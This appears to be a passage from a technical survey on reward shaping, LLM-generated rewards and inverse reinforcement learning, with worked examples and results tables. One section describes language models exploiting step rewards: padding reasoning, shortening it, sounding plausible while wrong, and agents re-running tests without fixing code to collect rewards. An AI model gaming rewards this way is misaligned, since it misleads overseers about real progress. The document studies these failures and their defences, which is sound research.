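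Two kinds of failure recurred. The first was reward flooding, in which small bonuses at every step outweighed the reward for finishing. One function for DoorKey gave 0.02 for each step forward, and the agent walked in circles and succeeded in only about 5% of episodes. With γ = 0.99, collecting this bonus on three steps out of four indefinitely yields a discounted return of about 1.5, while reaching the goal yields at most 1 plus a few bonuses on the way. In the second, the language model's function misrepresented the environment, for example by confusing the numbers that stand for actions. Bonuses too small to have any effect were rarer.

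To find such failures, the program trains an agent for 500 episodes and checks its average shaped reward and success rate. If the average reward is above 0.5 but fewer than 20% of episodes succeed, the agent may be collecting bonuses instead of finishing. If the average reward is below 0.1 and fewer than 10% of episodes succeed, the bonuses may be too weak. The language model then receives the warning, both numbers and its old code, and writes a new version. After at most three rounds, a new agent trains for 3,000 episodes with the final function. The table gives success rates over the last 100 of these episodes, averaged over ten runs.

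| Task | Task reward only | Code from one attempt | Code after repairs | Human-written shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, 8 × 8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

On DoorKey, success depended mostly on which function the language model happened to write. Among agents trained with five functions and five random seeds per function, the choice of function explained about 96% of the variation in success.

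The table overstates the effect of the warnings, because the repair prompts also contained a general list of common mistakes that the one-attempt prompts lacked. With the list and the numbers but no specific warnings, success was 87.6% on DoorKey and 70.7% on KeyCorridor, compared with 68.6% and 11.5% with the numbers alone. In a stricter comparison, the one-attempt and repair prompts both included the list and a complete description of the environment, which also eliminated the coding errors. Across three language models and two tasks, none of the six differences was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Claude Opus 5 reached 84.2% on KeyCorridor in one attempt and 99.9% after repairs. A small evolutionary search with the same number of calls and episodes did about as well as the repair loop.

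The checks can also do harm on tasks without a clear measure of success. For simulated running robots, the recorded success rate was always zero, so the program warned of bonus-collecting in every round and the language model removed useful parts of its reward.

None of these functions guarantees policy invariance, because nothing requires the language model to write a potential-based reward. Its code may leave out the discount factor, penalise standing still, or add bonuses that it never subtracts later. The lower scores on LavaGap and FourRooms could therefore mean that shaping slowed learning or that it changed the best policy, and success rates alone can't distinguish the two. A designer could restore the guarantee by asking the language model only for Φ and using fixed code to compute the discounted difference in Φ between successive states.

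### Potentials from comparisons of images

In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) learn such a potential from images. The designer supplies a camera view of the task and a short description of the goal, such as "Open a drawer." The agent first explores without guidance for 10,000 steps while the program saves images. The program then picks random pairs of images and prompts a vision-language model to judge which one better achieves the goal. The model describes what the two images share and how they differ, then outputs a number that stands for "first", "second" or "no difference".

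A second network learns to give each image a score r that agrees with these answers. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, the same formula with which SORS ranks whole attempts. The potential squeezes the score into a fixed range:

Φ(s) = 0.9 / (1 + exp(−r(s)))

Scores of 0 and 2 become potentials of 0.45 and about 0.79. With γ = 0.99, moving from the first state to the second adds about 0.33 to the reward, and moving back subtracts about the same amount. Terminal states have a potential of 0. Since the potential stays below 0.9 and the goal reward is 1, the reward for ending the episode at the goal is still positive after the previous state's potential is subtracted.

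Every 4,000 steps, the program collects 20 new comparisons, continues training the scoring network and recomputes the shaping rewards in the replay buffer. Each shaping reward is a difference between two potentials, and the program has to update both, because updating only one can make wandering look better than finishing. The published algorithm describes this step in one line that doesn't list the two potentials separately. If the program updates both, the agent trains on exact potential-based shaping between updates. Müller and Kudenko warn that the frequent updates may still hinder convergence.

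The potential-based method was compared with RL-VLM-F, which uses the learned score directly as a reward, here added to the task reward. On all five simulated robot-arm tasks, with five runs each, the potential-based method did better than the task reward alone. RL-VLM-F did about as well as the potential-based method at opening a window and a microwave, but it interfered with learning on the other three tasks, where errors in the judgements could change what the agent was trying to achieve.

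The judgements came from small models with 8 and 16 billion parameters and were often wrong. They agreed with the true distances 75% of the time for the microwave and 59% for pressing a button. The button-pressing agent still learned faster with this potential than with a dense reward designed by people. For opening a drawer or a door, accuracy was about 48%, no better than always choosing the same position in the pair. One of the models chose the second image at least 80% of the time. Because the program presents pairs in random order, this bias mostly brings the scores of different images closer together and doesn't consistently reverse their order. Even on the drawer and door tasks, shaping worked slightly better than the task reward alone.

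To test the effect of errors, the researchers replaced the vision-language model with a program that knew the correct answers and gave wrong ones at a chosen rate. On the door task, with 20 runs per setting, labels that were at least 60% correct made learning faster, and higher accuracy generally helped more. When most labels were wrong, agents initially did worse than agents trained on the task reward alone, but they eventually learned the task and overtook those agents, even when every label was wrong.

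The labels can't have pointed these last agents towards the goal, and Müller and Kudenko suggest that shaping made exploration more efficient. One possible reason is that the potential is always positive, so a step that leaves it unchanged brings a penalty of up to 0.009, which encourages the agent to try something new. Another is that the agents without shaping used a replay buffer five times as large. A comparison with a constant potential and buffers of equal size would show how much the knowledge in the labels contributes.

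### Subgoals for web agents

In these experiments, the pretrained model guided a separate, smaller learner, but a language model can also be the agent that learns. It writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. The state is the text so far, and the action is the next token or complete step. The reward is often as sparse as in the corridor, with 1 for a correct final answer or a finished task and 0 otherwise.

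Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026), in *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, trained a language model to carry out tasks on websites. They first examined why existing agents failed and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro got stuck midway in 48% of its attempts, often repeating the same actions. Their method, MiRA, uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to split each task into subgoals. For example, the subgoals for finding the total of an invoice are to open the invoice section, search for the invoice, open its details and read the total.

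Completing subgoals was a useful but imperfect sign of success. Of the attempts that completed every subgoal, 79% succeeded, but 40% of successful attempts skipped at least one. These attempts came from an agent already trained with MiRA, so the agreement could be weaker for other agents.

The subgoals then provide labels for a network P that estimates progress from 0 to 1. Suppose a successful attempt takes nine steps and completes the first two of its three subgoals at steps 2 and 4. The label rises evenly from 0 to 1/3 by step 2, to 2/3 by step 4 and to 1 by step 9. At step 7 it is therefore about 0.87. The third subgoal may be complete by step 6, but the label keeps rising so that the agent also learns to check its work and finish. P trains only on successful attempts. During reinforcement learning, the added reward is

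α[P(s') − P(s)], with α = 0.3

This resembles potential-based shaping, but the formula leaves out γ even though the agent learns with γ = 0.9. The method also doesn't set P to 0 at the end of an episode. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they follow a practical version rather than the classical one.

The difference can change which behaviour is best. Suppose one route makes a quarter of the progress on each of its first three steps and then gets stuck, while another shows no progress for 19 steps and succeeds on the 20th. Under the task reward, the first route is worth 0 and the second is worth 0.9¹⁹ ≈ 0.135. With the added reward, the first is worth 0.075 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81) ≈ 0.203 and the second is worth 1.3 × 0.135 ≈ 0.176. The route that gets stuck now scores higher. Exact shaping with this potential would leave the values at 0 and 0.135.

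The paper argues that the bonus doesn't change the original goal because a separate critic learns to predict success from the task reward alone. But the program also adds the bonus when it updates the policy. Even an exact potential-based bonus cancels out when actions are compared only if the critic predicts V − Φ, but this critic predicts only V.

In the experiments, the success rate was 30.9% with α = 0, 36.4% with α = 0.3 and 25.5% with α = 0.8. The drop at α = 0.8 fits the concern that the bonus competes with the task, although exact shaping can also slow learning if it is badly scaled.

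On WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 web tasks, the full method raised the success rate of the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model from 6.4% to 43.0%. Most of this gain came from training on demonstrations, which brought the model to 30.9% before reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning without the progress bonus reached about 35%, so the bonus added roughly 8 percentage points. With the full method, the model got stuck midway in about 21% of attempts, down from 33% after training on demonstrations, but the share that ended with a wrong answer or on the wrong page rose to about 31%. One cause may be that the model judging success during training often failed to check the details of an answer when the agent had reached the right page.

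Subgoals can also help without training. When Gemini 2.5 Pro checked its progress against a list of subgoals as it worked, its success rate rose from 23.0% to 32.1%.

### Rewards for the steps of a proof

A program can check each step of a formal proof, whereas judging progress on a website requires another model. Lean is a language and program for writing and checking mathematical proofs. A Lean proof is a series of commands called tactics, and Lean reports where an error occurs. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) uses these reports to assign rewards to individual tactics.

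The method builds on group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which has the model write several proofs of the same theorem, in this case four. A correct proof gets a reward of 1 and a failed one gets 0. The method then makes the tokens of each proof more or less likely depending on how its reward compares with the group average. If all four proofs fail, their rewards are equal and the comparison gives no signal.

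The new method adds a score for each tactic. Every tactic in a correct proof gets 1. In a failed proof, tactics before the first error get −0.05, and the failing tactic and everything after it get −0.1. The method then subtracts the group's average outcome from each score. If one proof in four succeeds, the scores become 0.75, −0.30 and −0.35. If none succeeds, they stay at −0.05 and −0.1, so the model learns to avoid the failing tactic more strongly than the valid ones before it. The score affects only the first token of each tactic, which usually names the command and so sets the proof's direction.

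The table gives the share of theorems that STP-Lean, a model with 7 billion parameters, proved within 64 attempts. MiniF2F contains mostly competition problems and ProofNet contains university-level ones.

| Training reward | MiniF2F | ProofNet |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 56.7% | 19.1% |
| Whole proof only | 57.9% | 19.0% |
| Tactics only | 56.8% | 17.9% |
| Both | 59.2% | 19.0% |

Adding tactic scores to the whole-proof reward improved results on MiniF2F by 1.3 percentage points, or about three of its 244 problems, but did not improve results on ProofNet. With 32 attempts, the combined reward added 1.4 points on MiniF2F and 1.2 on ProofNet. On a second model with 64 attempts, the gains were 0.4 and 0.9 points. Which tokens received the scores mattered about as much as the scores did. Spreading each score over all the tokens of a tactic lowered STP-Lean's result on MiniF2F from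 59.2% to 57.8%.

Kim and Yun imitate potential-based shaping but claim no guarantee. Their ideal potential is the probability that the model will complete a valid proof from the tactics written so far. It rises with each correct step and falls to 0 at the first error. They don't estimate this probability, but their three scores follow the same order.

They also point out that, with γ = 1, any series of rewards along a single proof can be written as differences of some potential. But that potential depends on how the proof continues, because the same opening tactic gets 1 if the proof later succeeds and −0.05 if it fails. Its starting value therefore differs between proofs and doesn't cancel when the method compares them. A correct proof gets 1 per tactic, so ten tactics earn 10 and five earn only 5. This could encourage padding, although averaging the update over the tokens in a proof weakens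 the effect. Average proof length stayed stable during training.

A valid step may also be useless. In one failed proof of a problem from the 2019 International Mathematical Olympiad, the model substituted small numbers into an equation nine times and then called a tactic for linear arithmetic, which couldn't solve the problem. The substitutions were valid, so the model received only the smaller penalty for them, although they made no real progress. The ideal potential would have reflected this lack of progress before Lean reported an error.

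### When the trained model exploits step rewards

Most reasoning tasks have no equivalent of Lean, so developers often train a process reward model, a network that scores each intermediate step. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that if this network rewards steps that merely look plausible, the model trained with it may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists other ways models exploit their rewards, including meaningless repetition, very short reasoning and correct answers reached through faulty logic.

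Adding up step scores can cause both repetition and short reasoning. Suppose each score is the estimated probability that the step is correct. Ten easy steps at 0.9 total 9 and two total 1.8, so the model gets more reward by adding filler. If each score is instead the logarithm of that probability, a form the textbook gives, each easy step lowers the total by about 0.105. Ten steps then lower it by 1.05 and two by 0.21, so the model gets more reward by writing less.

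The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes research that identified summing future scores as a main cause of this exploitation. Using the lowest future score instead of the sum substantially reduced the problem. If the scores are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, the lowest is 0.2, and extra steps that score 0.9 can't raise it. The survey adds that every extra shaping term gives the model something new to exploit.

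Agents that use software tools can earn step rewards without doing the work those rewards are meant to encourage. In *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026), a language model judges whether an agent has followed certain working practices, such as repeatedly fixing a program and testing it again. An agent can meet this condition by running the same test several times without fixing anything. To prevent this, the paper uses fixed checks for repeated commands, commands that do nothing and similar tricks. Each step gets −1 if it breaks a rule and 0 otherwise, so the agent can't accumulate reward by passing the checks.

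A model trained with an exploitable reward doesn't always exploit it in the obvious way. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) searches over reward functions for school mathematics problems. Three of the five best rewards it found count features of the model's reasoning without checking the answer, and one of them gives 3 points for writing at least three lines. The model trained with that reward wrote about six lines on average over 1,319 test problems. Correct answers had more lines than wrong ones, and 63% of the lines in correct answers contained arithmetic, compared with 51% in wrong answers. The model was therefore not simply adding empty lines to reach the threshold, though the test doesn't rule out subtler exploitation.

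## Shaping and the ambiguity of rewards inferred from behaviour

In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), an observer, usually a program, watches an agent or a person act and infers the reward function behind the actions. Engineers use IRL for tasks that are easier to demonstrate than to describe. Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that it has also been used to understand animal behaviour.

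The central difficulty in inferring rewards from behaviour is that many rewards explain the same behaviour. If every reward in the six-cell corridor were 0, walking right would be optimal, but so would any other behaviour. A program that only has to copy the behaviour can use any reward that produces it, but an observer who wants to know what someone values, or what they would do in new circumstances, needs the right one. The difficulty remains even with unlimited data and exact knowledge of how the agent turns rewards into actions, and observers of people never have that knowledge.

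### Policy invariance read backwards

Because potential-based shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged, optimal behaviour can't reveal whether its reward was shaped.

Suppose an observer watches an agent walk down the corridor and infers a table with one reward for each action in each cell. The table might contain the task reward, which is 1 for stepping right from cell 4 and 0 for every other action. It could also contain the task reward shaped by V*, which is 0 for every step right and negative for every step left, such as −0.171 in cell 3. Both tables make walking right optimal, so the demonstrations fit both equally well.

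Suppose the two actions swap effects, so that "right" moves the agent left and "left" moves it right. The shaped table still gives 0 for "right" in every cell. An agent that trains on it always chooses "right" and ends up against the wall in cell 0, with a return of 0. Reaching the goal from cell 3 would take two "left" actions and give a return of −0.171 − 0.9 × 0.19 ≈ −0.342. The original reward for entering cell 5 still works, because the agent can learn that "left" now leads there.

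The table fails after the swap because it records each bonus under an action, and those bonuses are correct only if the action still leads where it used to. If a program instead recomputed γΦ(s') − Φ(s) from the cell the agent actually enters, the shaping bonus would remain harmless. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) describes the general case, in which a shaped reward over states and actions can stop being equivalent to the true reward as soon as the transitions change.

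In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) compare this problem to Robert Lucas's 1976 critique of economic models. Lucas argued that people's decision rules change when government policy changes, so a model of the old rules can't predict behaviour under the new policy.

### Exactly how much stays hidden

An agent that always takes the best action shows which action is best but not by how much. Many IRL methods therefore assume an entropy-regularised agent, which maximises its reward plus λ times the entropy of its choices, a measure of their randomness. Such an agent takes every action sometimes, and better actions more often:

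π(a | s) = exp([Q(s, a) − V(s)] / λ)

Here Q and V include the future entropy bonuses, and Q(s, a) is r(s, a) + γE[V(s')], where E is the average over possible next states. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + V(s) − γE[V(s')]

With enough observations, the observer can estimate π and the transition probabilities. Cao and colleagues assume that the observer also knows γ and λ, so only V is unknown. They prove that the behaviour contains no information about V. For any function v over the states, replacing V with v gives exactly one reward, and an agent with that reward has the policy π and the value function v.

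Suppose the agent steps right from cell 3 with probability 0.8, and λ is 0.1. With v = 0 everywhere, the inferred rewards are −0.022 for right and −0.161 for left. If v is instead 0.81 in cell 2, 0.9 in cell 3 and 1 in cell 4, the reward for right stays at −0.022 and the reward for left becomes 0.010. Left now has the higher immediate reward, but the agent still prefers right because cell 4 has a higher value than cell 2. The agent behaves the same way in both cases, so an observer can't tell whether it prefers right for the immediate reward or for the value of the next cell.

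Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. The corridor has five cells with two actions each, so the observer has to find ten rewards. The policy provides only five independent numbers, because the probability of one action in a cell determines the probability of the other. That leaves five numbers free, which are the values v of the five cells.

The difference between any two of these rewards is a potential-based bonus, averaged over the possible next states. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Adamczyk, Arriojas and colleagues, 2022) combines this result with the theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell. For entropy-regularised agents in a given environment, potential-based shaping is the only change to the reward that preserves the optimal policy. An ordinary optimal agent's behaviour reveals less about its reward. A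 penalty of 5 for every step left doesn't change what it does in the corridor, but an entropy-regularised agent would step left less often, and the observer would notice.

These proofs cover finite sets of states and actions. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends the result to general sets of states and actions, including continuous positions and movements, for episodes of fixed length. In this setting, behaviour determines the reward up to potential-based shaping and changes to the reward in situations that occur with probability zero.

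### What a second environment adds

The observer can recover the hidden values by watching agents with the same reward act under different conditions. Suppose two entropy-regularised agents have the same reward, but one has a discount factor of 0 and the other is far-sighted. The first agent considers only its next reward, so its choices reveal the differences in reward between actions in the same cell, but not how rewards in one cell compare with those in another. The far-sighted agent's choices also depend on the values of the cells that come next. Subtracting the known differences in immediate reward leaves the difference in value between those cells.

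Cao and colleagues prove that two discount factors, or two sets of transition probabilities, determine the reward up to a constant if the pair is "value-distinguishing". Neither discount factor has to be 0. Each combination of state and action gives one linear equation in the two agents' unknown value functions, and the pair is value-distinguishing if these equations leave only a constant undetermined. The corridor gives ten equations for ten unknown values. A second discount factor is enough to solve them, and so is watching the agent in both the ordinary corridor and the one with swapped controls. Swapping the controls can therefore help to infer the right reward as well as expose a badly inferred one.

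The leftover constant is harmless in the never-ending tasks that the theorem covers, because it adds the same amount to every policy's return. In episodes that end, a constant affects behaviour, as when 0.2 per step made wandering better than finishing. The observer can therefore also determine the constant in the corridor, using the fact that no reward follows cell 5.

In practice, observers have to estimate the policies from limited data. If the two environments are nearly alike, such as when their discount factors are 0.90 and 0.91, small errors in these estimates can cause large errors in the inferred reward. Cao and colleagues point out that the equations have to be well conditioned, meaning that small errors in the data cause only small errors in the solution.

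A deadline can replace the second environment. On its last move, an agent has no future to consider, so it reveals only its immediate preferences, as an agent with a discount factor of 0 would. Its earlier moves then reveal the values. Cao and colleagues, extending work by Kim and colleagues (2021), show when these moves determine a reward that doesn't change over time, provided the observer knows any reward given at the end. In a deterministic environment where the agent can stay in its starting state and reach every state within d moves, a horizon of d + 1 moves is enough. In the corridor, the agent can stay in cell 0 because of the wall, and the furthest cell is five moves away, so six moves are enough.

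A single environment can also be enough if the observer knows that the reward depends only on the state, but this depends on the environment's layout. For example, suppose six rooms numbered 0 to 5 form a ring, and the agent has to move to a neighbouring room at every step. An extra reward of 1 in every even-numbered room doesn't change the agent's behaviour, because all routes from a given start alternate between even and odd rooms. If the agent could also stay where it is, its choices would reveal the extra reward.

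Cao and colleagues call an environment "reward-decomposable" if a chain of links connects any two states, where two states are linked if the agent can reach both from some third state in one step. In deterministic environments, a reward that depends only on the state is identifiable up to a constant exactly when this condition holds. Fu and colleagues had proposed a similar condition without specifying the role of the actions. This role matters because, with random transitions and only one available action, all states may be linked even though the agent makes no choices from which to infer the reward.

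### What different kinds of data leave open

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) works out what would remain unknown about a reward with unlimited data of several kinds, including behaviour. The paper allows the reward to depend on the next state as well as on the present state and action, which adds a second ambiguity. If an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, a reward of 1 for each state has the same effect on an agent's choices as a reward of 2 for one and 0 for the other, since the average is the same.

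| What the observer sees | What stays undetermined, besides rewards for moves that never occur |
|---|---|
| Every optimal action in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| Action probabilities of an entropy-regularised agent | Potential-based shaping, and how an action's average reward divides among next states |
| Noisy comparisons of whole episodes | Shaping with the same potential in every starting state |
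| Exact returns of whole episodes | Shaping with a potential of 0 in every starting state |
| Noisy comparisons of parts of episodes | Nothing |

The last three rows follow from the sum behind policy invariance. Shaping changes the return of a whole episode by −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. Any such shift is detectable from exact returns, but comparing whole episodes reveals it only if it differs between starting states. In part of an episode, the potential of the last state also remains in the total, so comparing parts can reveal the shaping completely.

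A "noisy" person sometimes prefers the worse of two options, and does so more often when their rewards are close. If the person's choices follow the formula that SORS uses to rank attempts, an observer can infer the size of the difference in reward from the rate of mistakes. A person who never made mistakes would reveal only the order of the options. The observer therefore learns more from noisy choices, but only if people make mistakes in exactly the way the formula assumes.

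Skalse and colleagues judge a data source by whether its remaining ambiguity affects the intended use. Most sources are sufficient for finding an optimal policy in the same environment, because all the rewards that fit the data lead to the same policy. Error-free comparisons are an exception because, as with SORS, the order of the outcomes doesn't determine whether a gamble is better than a safe option. Combining two sources helps when each removes some ambiguity that the other doesn't. But in a single environment, most sources leave similar ambiguities, so Skalse and colleagues also suggest collecting data from several environments.

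### How many demonstrations it takes

The observer also faces ordinary statistical error when the number of demonstrations is limited. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour study how fast this error shrinks when the reward is a weighted sum of d known features, such as speed, distance and effort, and the observer must find the weights. They analyse a standard method for finding the reward under which the expert's behaviour is closest to optimal.

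With n demonstrations, the squared error in the weights and the excess error in imitation both shrink in proportion to 1/n. The imitation error compares the distributions of whole episodes that the expert and the learned policy produce. Earlier analyses of IRL guaranteed only 1/√n for the excess error, so reducing it to a tenth would take a hundred times as many demonstrations, rather than ten times as many under the new bound.

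They also prove that no method can do much better in the simplest case, where the environment is deterministic and some choice of weights explains the expert exactly. For any method and any given weights, there are nearby weights for which the method's squared error is at least about λd/n at least half the time. The upper bound matches this apart from logarithmic factors. With random transitions the upper bound can be larger, and it is not known whether a practical method can close the gap. The work is purely theoretical.

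Both bounds assume that no combination of the features amounts to shaping. If one feature is a difference of potentials, its weight has no effect on behaviour, and no number of demonstrations can reveal it. The results then apply only to the part of the reward that affects behaviour. The error measure reflects this by counting errors more heavily the more they change the agent's behaviour.

### Separating the reward from the shaping

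An observer with data from only one environment has to restrict the form of the inferred reward before using it in another. Skalse and colleagues prove that, without such a restriction, a reward function that fits the first environment perfectly can give an action any average reward in the second wherever the action's transition probabilities differ between the two. In the ordinary corridor, for example, "right" never leads from cell 3 to cell 2, so the demonstrations do not constrain the reward for that combination of state, action and next state. When the controls are swapped, every move is a combination that never occurred in the ordinary corridor.

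Fu and colleagues propose such a restriction in adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL). Their method trains two components against each other. One is an agent with policy π. The other, the discriminator, estimates the probability that a move came from the expert and not from the agent:

D = exp(f) / [exp(f) + π(a | s)]

The function f is a neural network that the method adjusts to make these estimates more accurate. The agent meanwhile learns to produce moves that look like the expert's, using the reward

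log D − log(1 − D) = f − log π(a | s)

This is f plus an entropy bonus with λ = 1, so f acts as the inferred reward. When the agent matches the expert, the discriminator cannot distinguish between them, so D is ½ everywhere. Then f equals the logarithm of the expert's policy, which is Q − V.

If f can be any function of state and action, this is the fragile kind of reward. For an ordinary optimal agent in the corridor, Q* − V* is the very table that gives 0 for "right" and −0.171 for "left" in cell 3. AIRL therefore splits f into two networks:

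f = g(s) + γh(s') − h(s)

The second network, h, learns the shaping so that g doesn't have to. Because g depends only on the state, it can't represent a preference for an action. Fu and colleagues prove that at the optimum g equals the true reward plus a constant and h equals V plus a constant. After training, the user keeps g and discards h. In the corridor, g would single out cell 5, and an agent with swapped controls could learn to reach it.

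The proof requires deterministic transitions, a true reward that depends only on the state, and links between all the states. The constant can again affect which policy is optimal if the new task has episodes that end. Fu and colleagues also state that only a state-only reward can keep the right policy optimal under every change of transitions. This is true of rewards over states and actions, but potential-based shaping computed from the actual next state is an exception.

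The researchers tested the split in random environments with 16 states and 4 actions. The state-only version recovered the true reward, and an agent trained on it behaved optimally after they changed the transitions. An agent trained on the version with a reward for each state and action did only slightly better than random. In a small maze, the expert went left round a wall, which the researchers then moved so that the agent had to go right. Only AIRL with a state-only reward reached the goal consistently; the other methods had learned to reward the old path.

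The hardest test used a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant", that had learned to run. The researchers shrank and disabled two of its front legs and trained it again with the inferred reward. It learned to turn round and crawl forward on its hind legs, with an average score of 130.3 over five runs, well short of the 315.5 achieved by training on the true reward. A policy copied directly from the expert scored −58.8 and did not move the robot forward.

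Restricting the reward to states can also reduce performance when the environment stays the same. On the Half-Cheetah running task, AIRL scored 1,839.8 with a reward over states and actions and 891.9 with a state-only reward. A state-only g can't represent a penalty for effort, for example, because the penalty depends on the action.

### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Any comparison of an inferred reward with a known one has to allow for shaping. In the corridor, the task reward and the same reward shaped by V* produce the same behaviour, but their correlation across the ten combinations of cell and action is only 0.31. One could instead train an agent on each reward and compare the results, but this is slow and may be unsafe outside a simulator.

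Gleave and colleagues (2021) devised a direct comparison called EPIC, for Equivalent Policy Invariant Comparison. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, explain how it works. EPIC first converts each reward R to a standard form:

C(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + E[γR(s', A, S') − R(s, A, S') − γR(S, A, S')]

The average is over random actions A and random states S and S' drawn from the same distribution. If R contains the bonus γΦ(s') − Φ(s), the second term of the formula cancels γΦ(s') and the third cancels −Φ(s). The terms that remain contain only the average potential, and they cancel one another. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two standard forms and converts it to a distance:

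√[(1 − ρ)/2]

The distance is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards and 1 for perfectly opposed ones. Multiplying a reward by a positive number or adding a constant doesn't change the distance.

The averages require a reward for every conceivable move, including impossible ones such as a jump from cell 0 to cell 4. A 10 × 10 grid with four directions of movement has 10,000 pairs of start and destination cells, but fewer than 400 possible moves. If a program has only a sample of recorded moves, many terms in the averages are missing, so the shaping no longer cancels.

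Nyanhongo and colleagues illustrate this with eight states, one action and γ = 0.5. The reward is 1 for every move plus shaping from random potentials between −20 and 20. EPIC's standard form of the reward for one move should be the same in all 1,000 simulations. Its standard deviation was 0 when the sample included every move, 2.84 when about a third were missing, and 7.36 when about 77% were missing, so the leftover shaping was much larger than the underlying reward.

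DARD, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance of Wulfe and colleagues (2022), averages over states that can follow s and s'. This avoids most impossible moves but not all. For the move from cell 2 to cell 3, DARD needs rewards for moves from cells 1 and 3, which can follow cell 2, to cells 2 and 4, which can follow cell 3. One of these moves, from cell 1 to cell 4, is impossible.

Nyanhongo and colleagues' method, the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD), adds four more averages to the formula. They chose the states in these averages so that the potentials cancel and the environment allows most of the required moves. The two averages that still involve other moves overlap with moves likely to be in the sample. In the eight-state example, both DARD and SRRD varied less than EPIC. In further tests, ranging from grid worlds to the strategy game StarCraft II, SRRD was better than DARD and EPIC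 at recognising that two inferred rewards came from the same agent. It takes more computation than EPIC when samples are large.

STARC is another family of distances, with upper and lower bounds that relate the distance to the worst loss from optimising the wrong reward. According to Nyanhongo and colleagues, some versions track that loss slightly better than EPIC and DARD, but they need value functions, which can take about as much work to compute as a policy.

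Relying on moves that actually occurred is a drawback when the reward is meant for a new environment. The shaped table that fails after the controls swap gives the same rewards as correctly computed shaping for every possible move in the ordinary corridor, so a distance based only on moves recorded there cannot distinguish the two. EPIC can distinguish them if it has rewards for impossible moves, such as "right" leading from cell 3 to cell 2, because they differ on those moves.

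## What makes inverse reinforcement learning stable

Researchers call IRL "stable" in at least three senses. Training stability means that the program settles on a reward and doesn't oscillate or collapse. Data stability means that slightly different demonstrations lead to similar rewards. Model robustness means that a slightly wrong assumption about the demonstrator, such as a wrong discount factor, does limited harm. A method can have some of these properties and still be useless. For example, a program that always returns a reward of 0 never oscillates and gives the same answer for all demonstrations.

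### Alternating between reward and policy

Many IRL programs alternate between two steps. They adjust the reward so that the expert's behaviour scores higher than the agent's, and then they train the agent on the new reward. Each step changes the problem the other solves.

Suppose an expert repeatedly chooses between actions A and B and picks A 60% of the time. The program looks for a number w, the reward for A minus the reward for B, and after each round it applies the rule

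w ← w + α(0.6 − the agent's share of A)

If the agent always takes the better action, its share of A is 0 or 1 and never 0.6, so w keeps rising and falling around zero. An entropy-regularised agent can match the expert. With λ = 0.1, it picks A 60% of the time when w is about 0.04. If α is 0.1, w settles at that value. If α is 1, w ends up alternating between 0.21 and −0.08, and the agent picks A 89% of the time in one round and 31% in the next. The demonstrations and the model of the expert are both correct in this example, so the oscillation comes only from the training.

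### Limiting how sharply the reward varies

Training gets harder when the agent learns from stored moves. *Lipschitzness Is All You Need to Tame Off-Policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis, 2020) studies this case in generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). Like AIRL, GAIL trains a discriminator D against the agent, but the agent's reward is −log(1 − D). GAIL aims to copy behaviour, and its reward measures resemblance to the expert, so the findings concern training stability and don't show whether the learned reward is the one the expert pursued.

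When the agent trains on a replay buffer, its Q-value targets shift because they depend on other estimates and because the reward keeps changing. The discriminator also compares the expert with a mixture of the agent's past policies instead of its current one. If the discriminator memorises the few expert moves it has, it rewards those exact moves and almost nothing around them, so the agent's reward becomes sparse.

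The remedy is to limit the slope of the discriminator. A function is k-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than k times the change in its input. To encourage this, the program adds a gradient penalty to the discriminator's training loss:

weight × (|∇D| − k)²

Here |∇D| is the slope of D at a sampled state-action pair. Blondé and colleagues mostly used k = 1 and a weight of 10. Penalising only slopes above k worked about equally well, which suggests that an upper limit on the slope is enough.

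They tested the gradient penalty on simulated robots, with up to ten demonstrations per task, each thinned to about 50 moves. Without the penalty, agents collected almost no reward. Spectral normalisation, which limits the size of the discriminator's weights, helped slightly. Adding random variation to the labels of expert moves helped considerably more, but scores stayed far below the expert's. With the gradient penalty, agents came close to the expert, and also varying the labels added little.

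The penalty mattered much less when agents trained only on fresh experience. They reached top performance without it, and learned faster without it in Ant and HalfCheetah. The penalty still sped up learning in the other three environments, Hopper, Walker2d and the difficult Humanoid task. This supports the explanation that stored data and bootstrapping cause much of the instability.

Several other remedies failed. Rescaling returns with running averages didn't help, and made performance worse in two environments, probably because the averages included outdated rewards. Smoothing the Q-values over neighbouring actions, which all the main experiments did, wasn't enough without the gradient penalty. Another method learned its reward from the demonstrations beforehand and then kept it fixed. This removed the problem of a changing reward, but the agents stopped improving once they could collect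 a steady reward by staying upright until time ran out.

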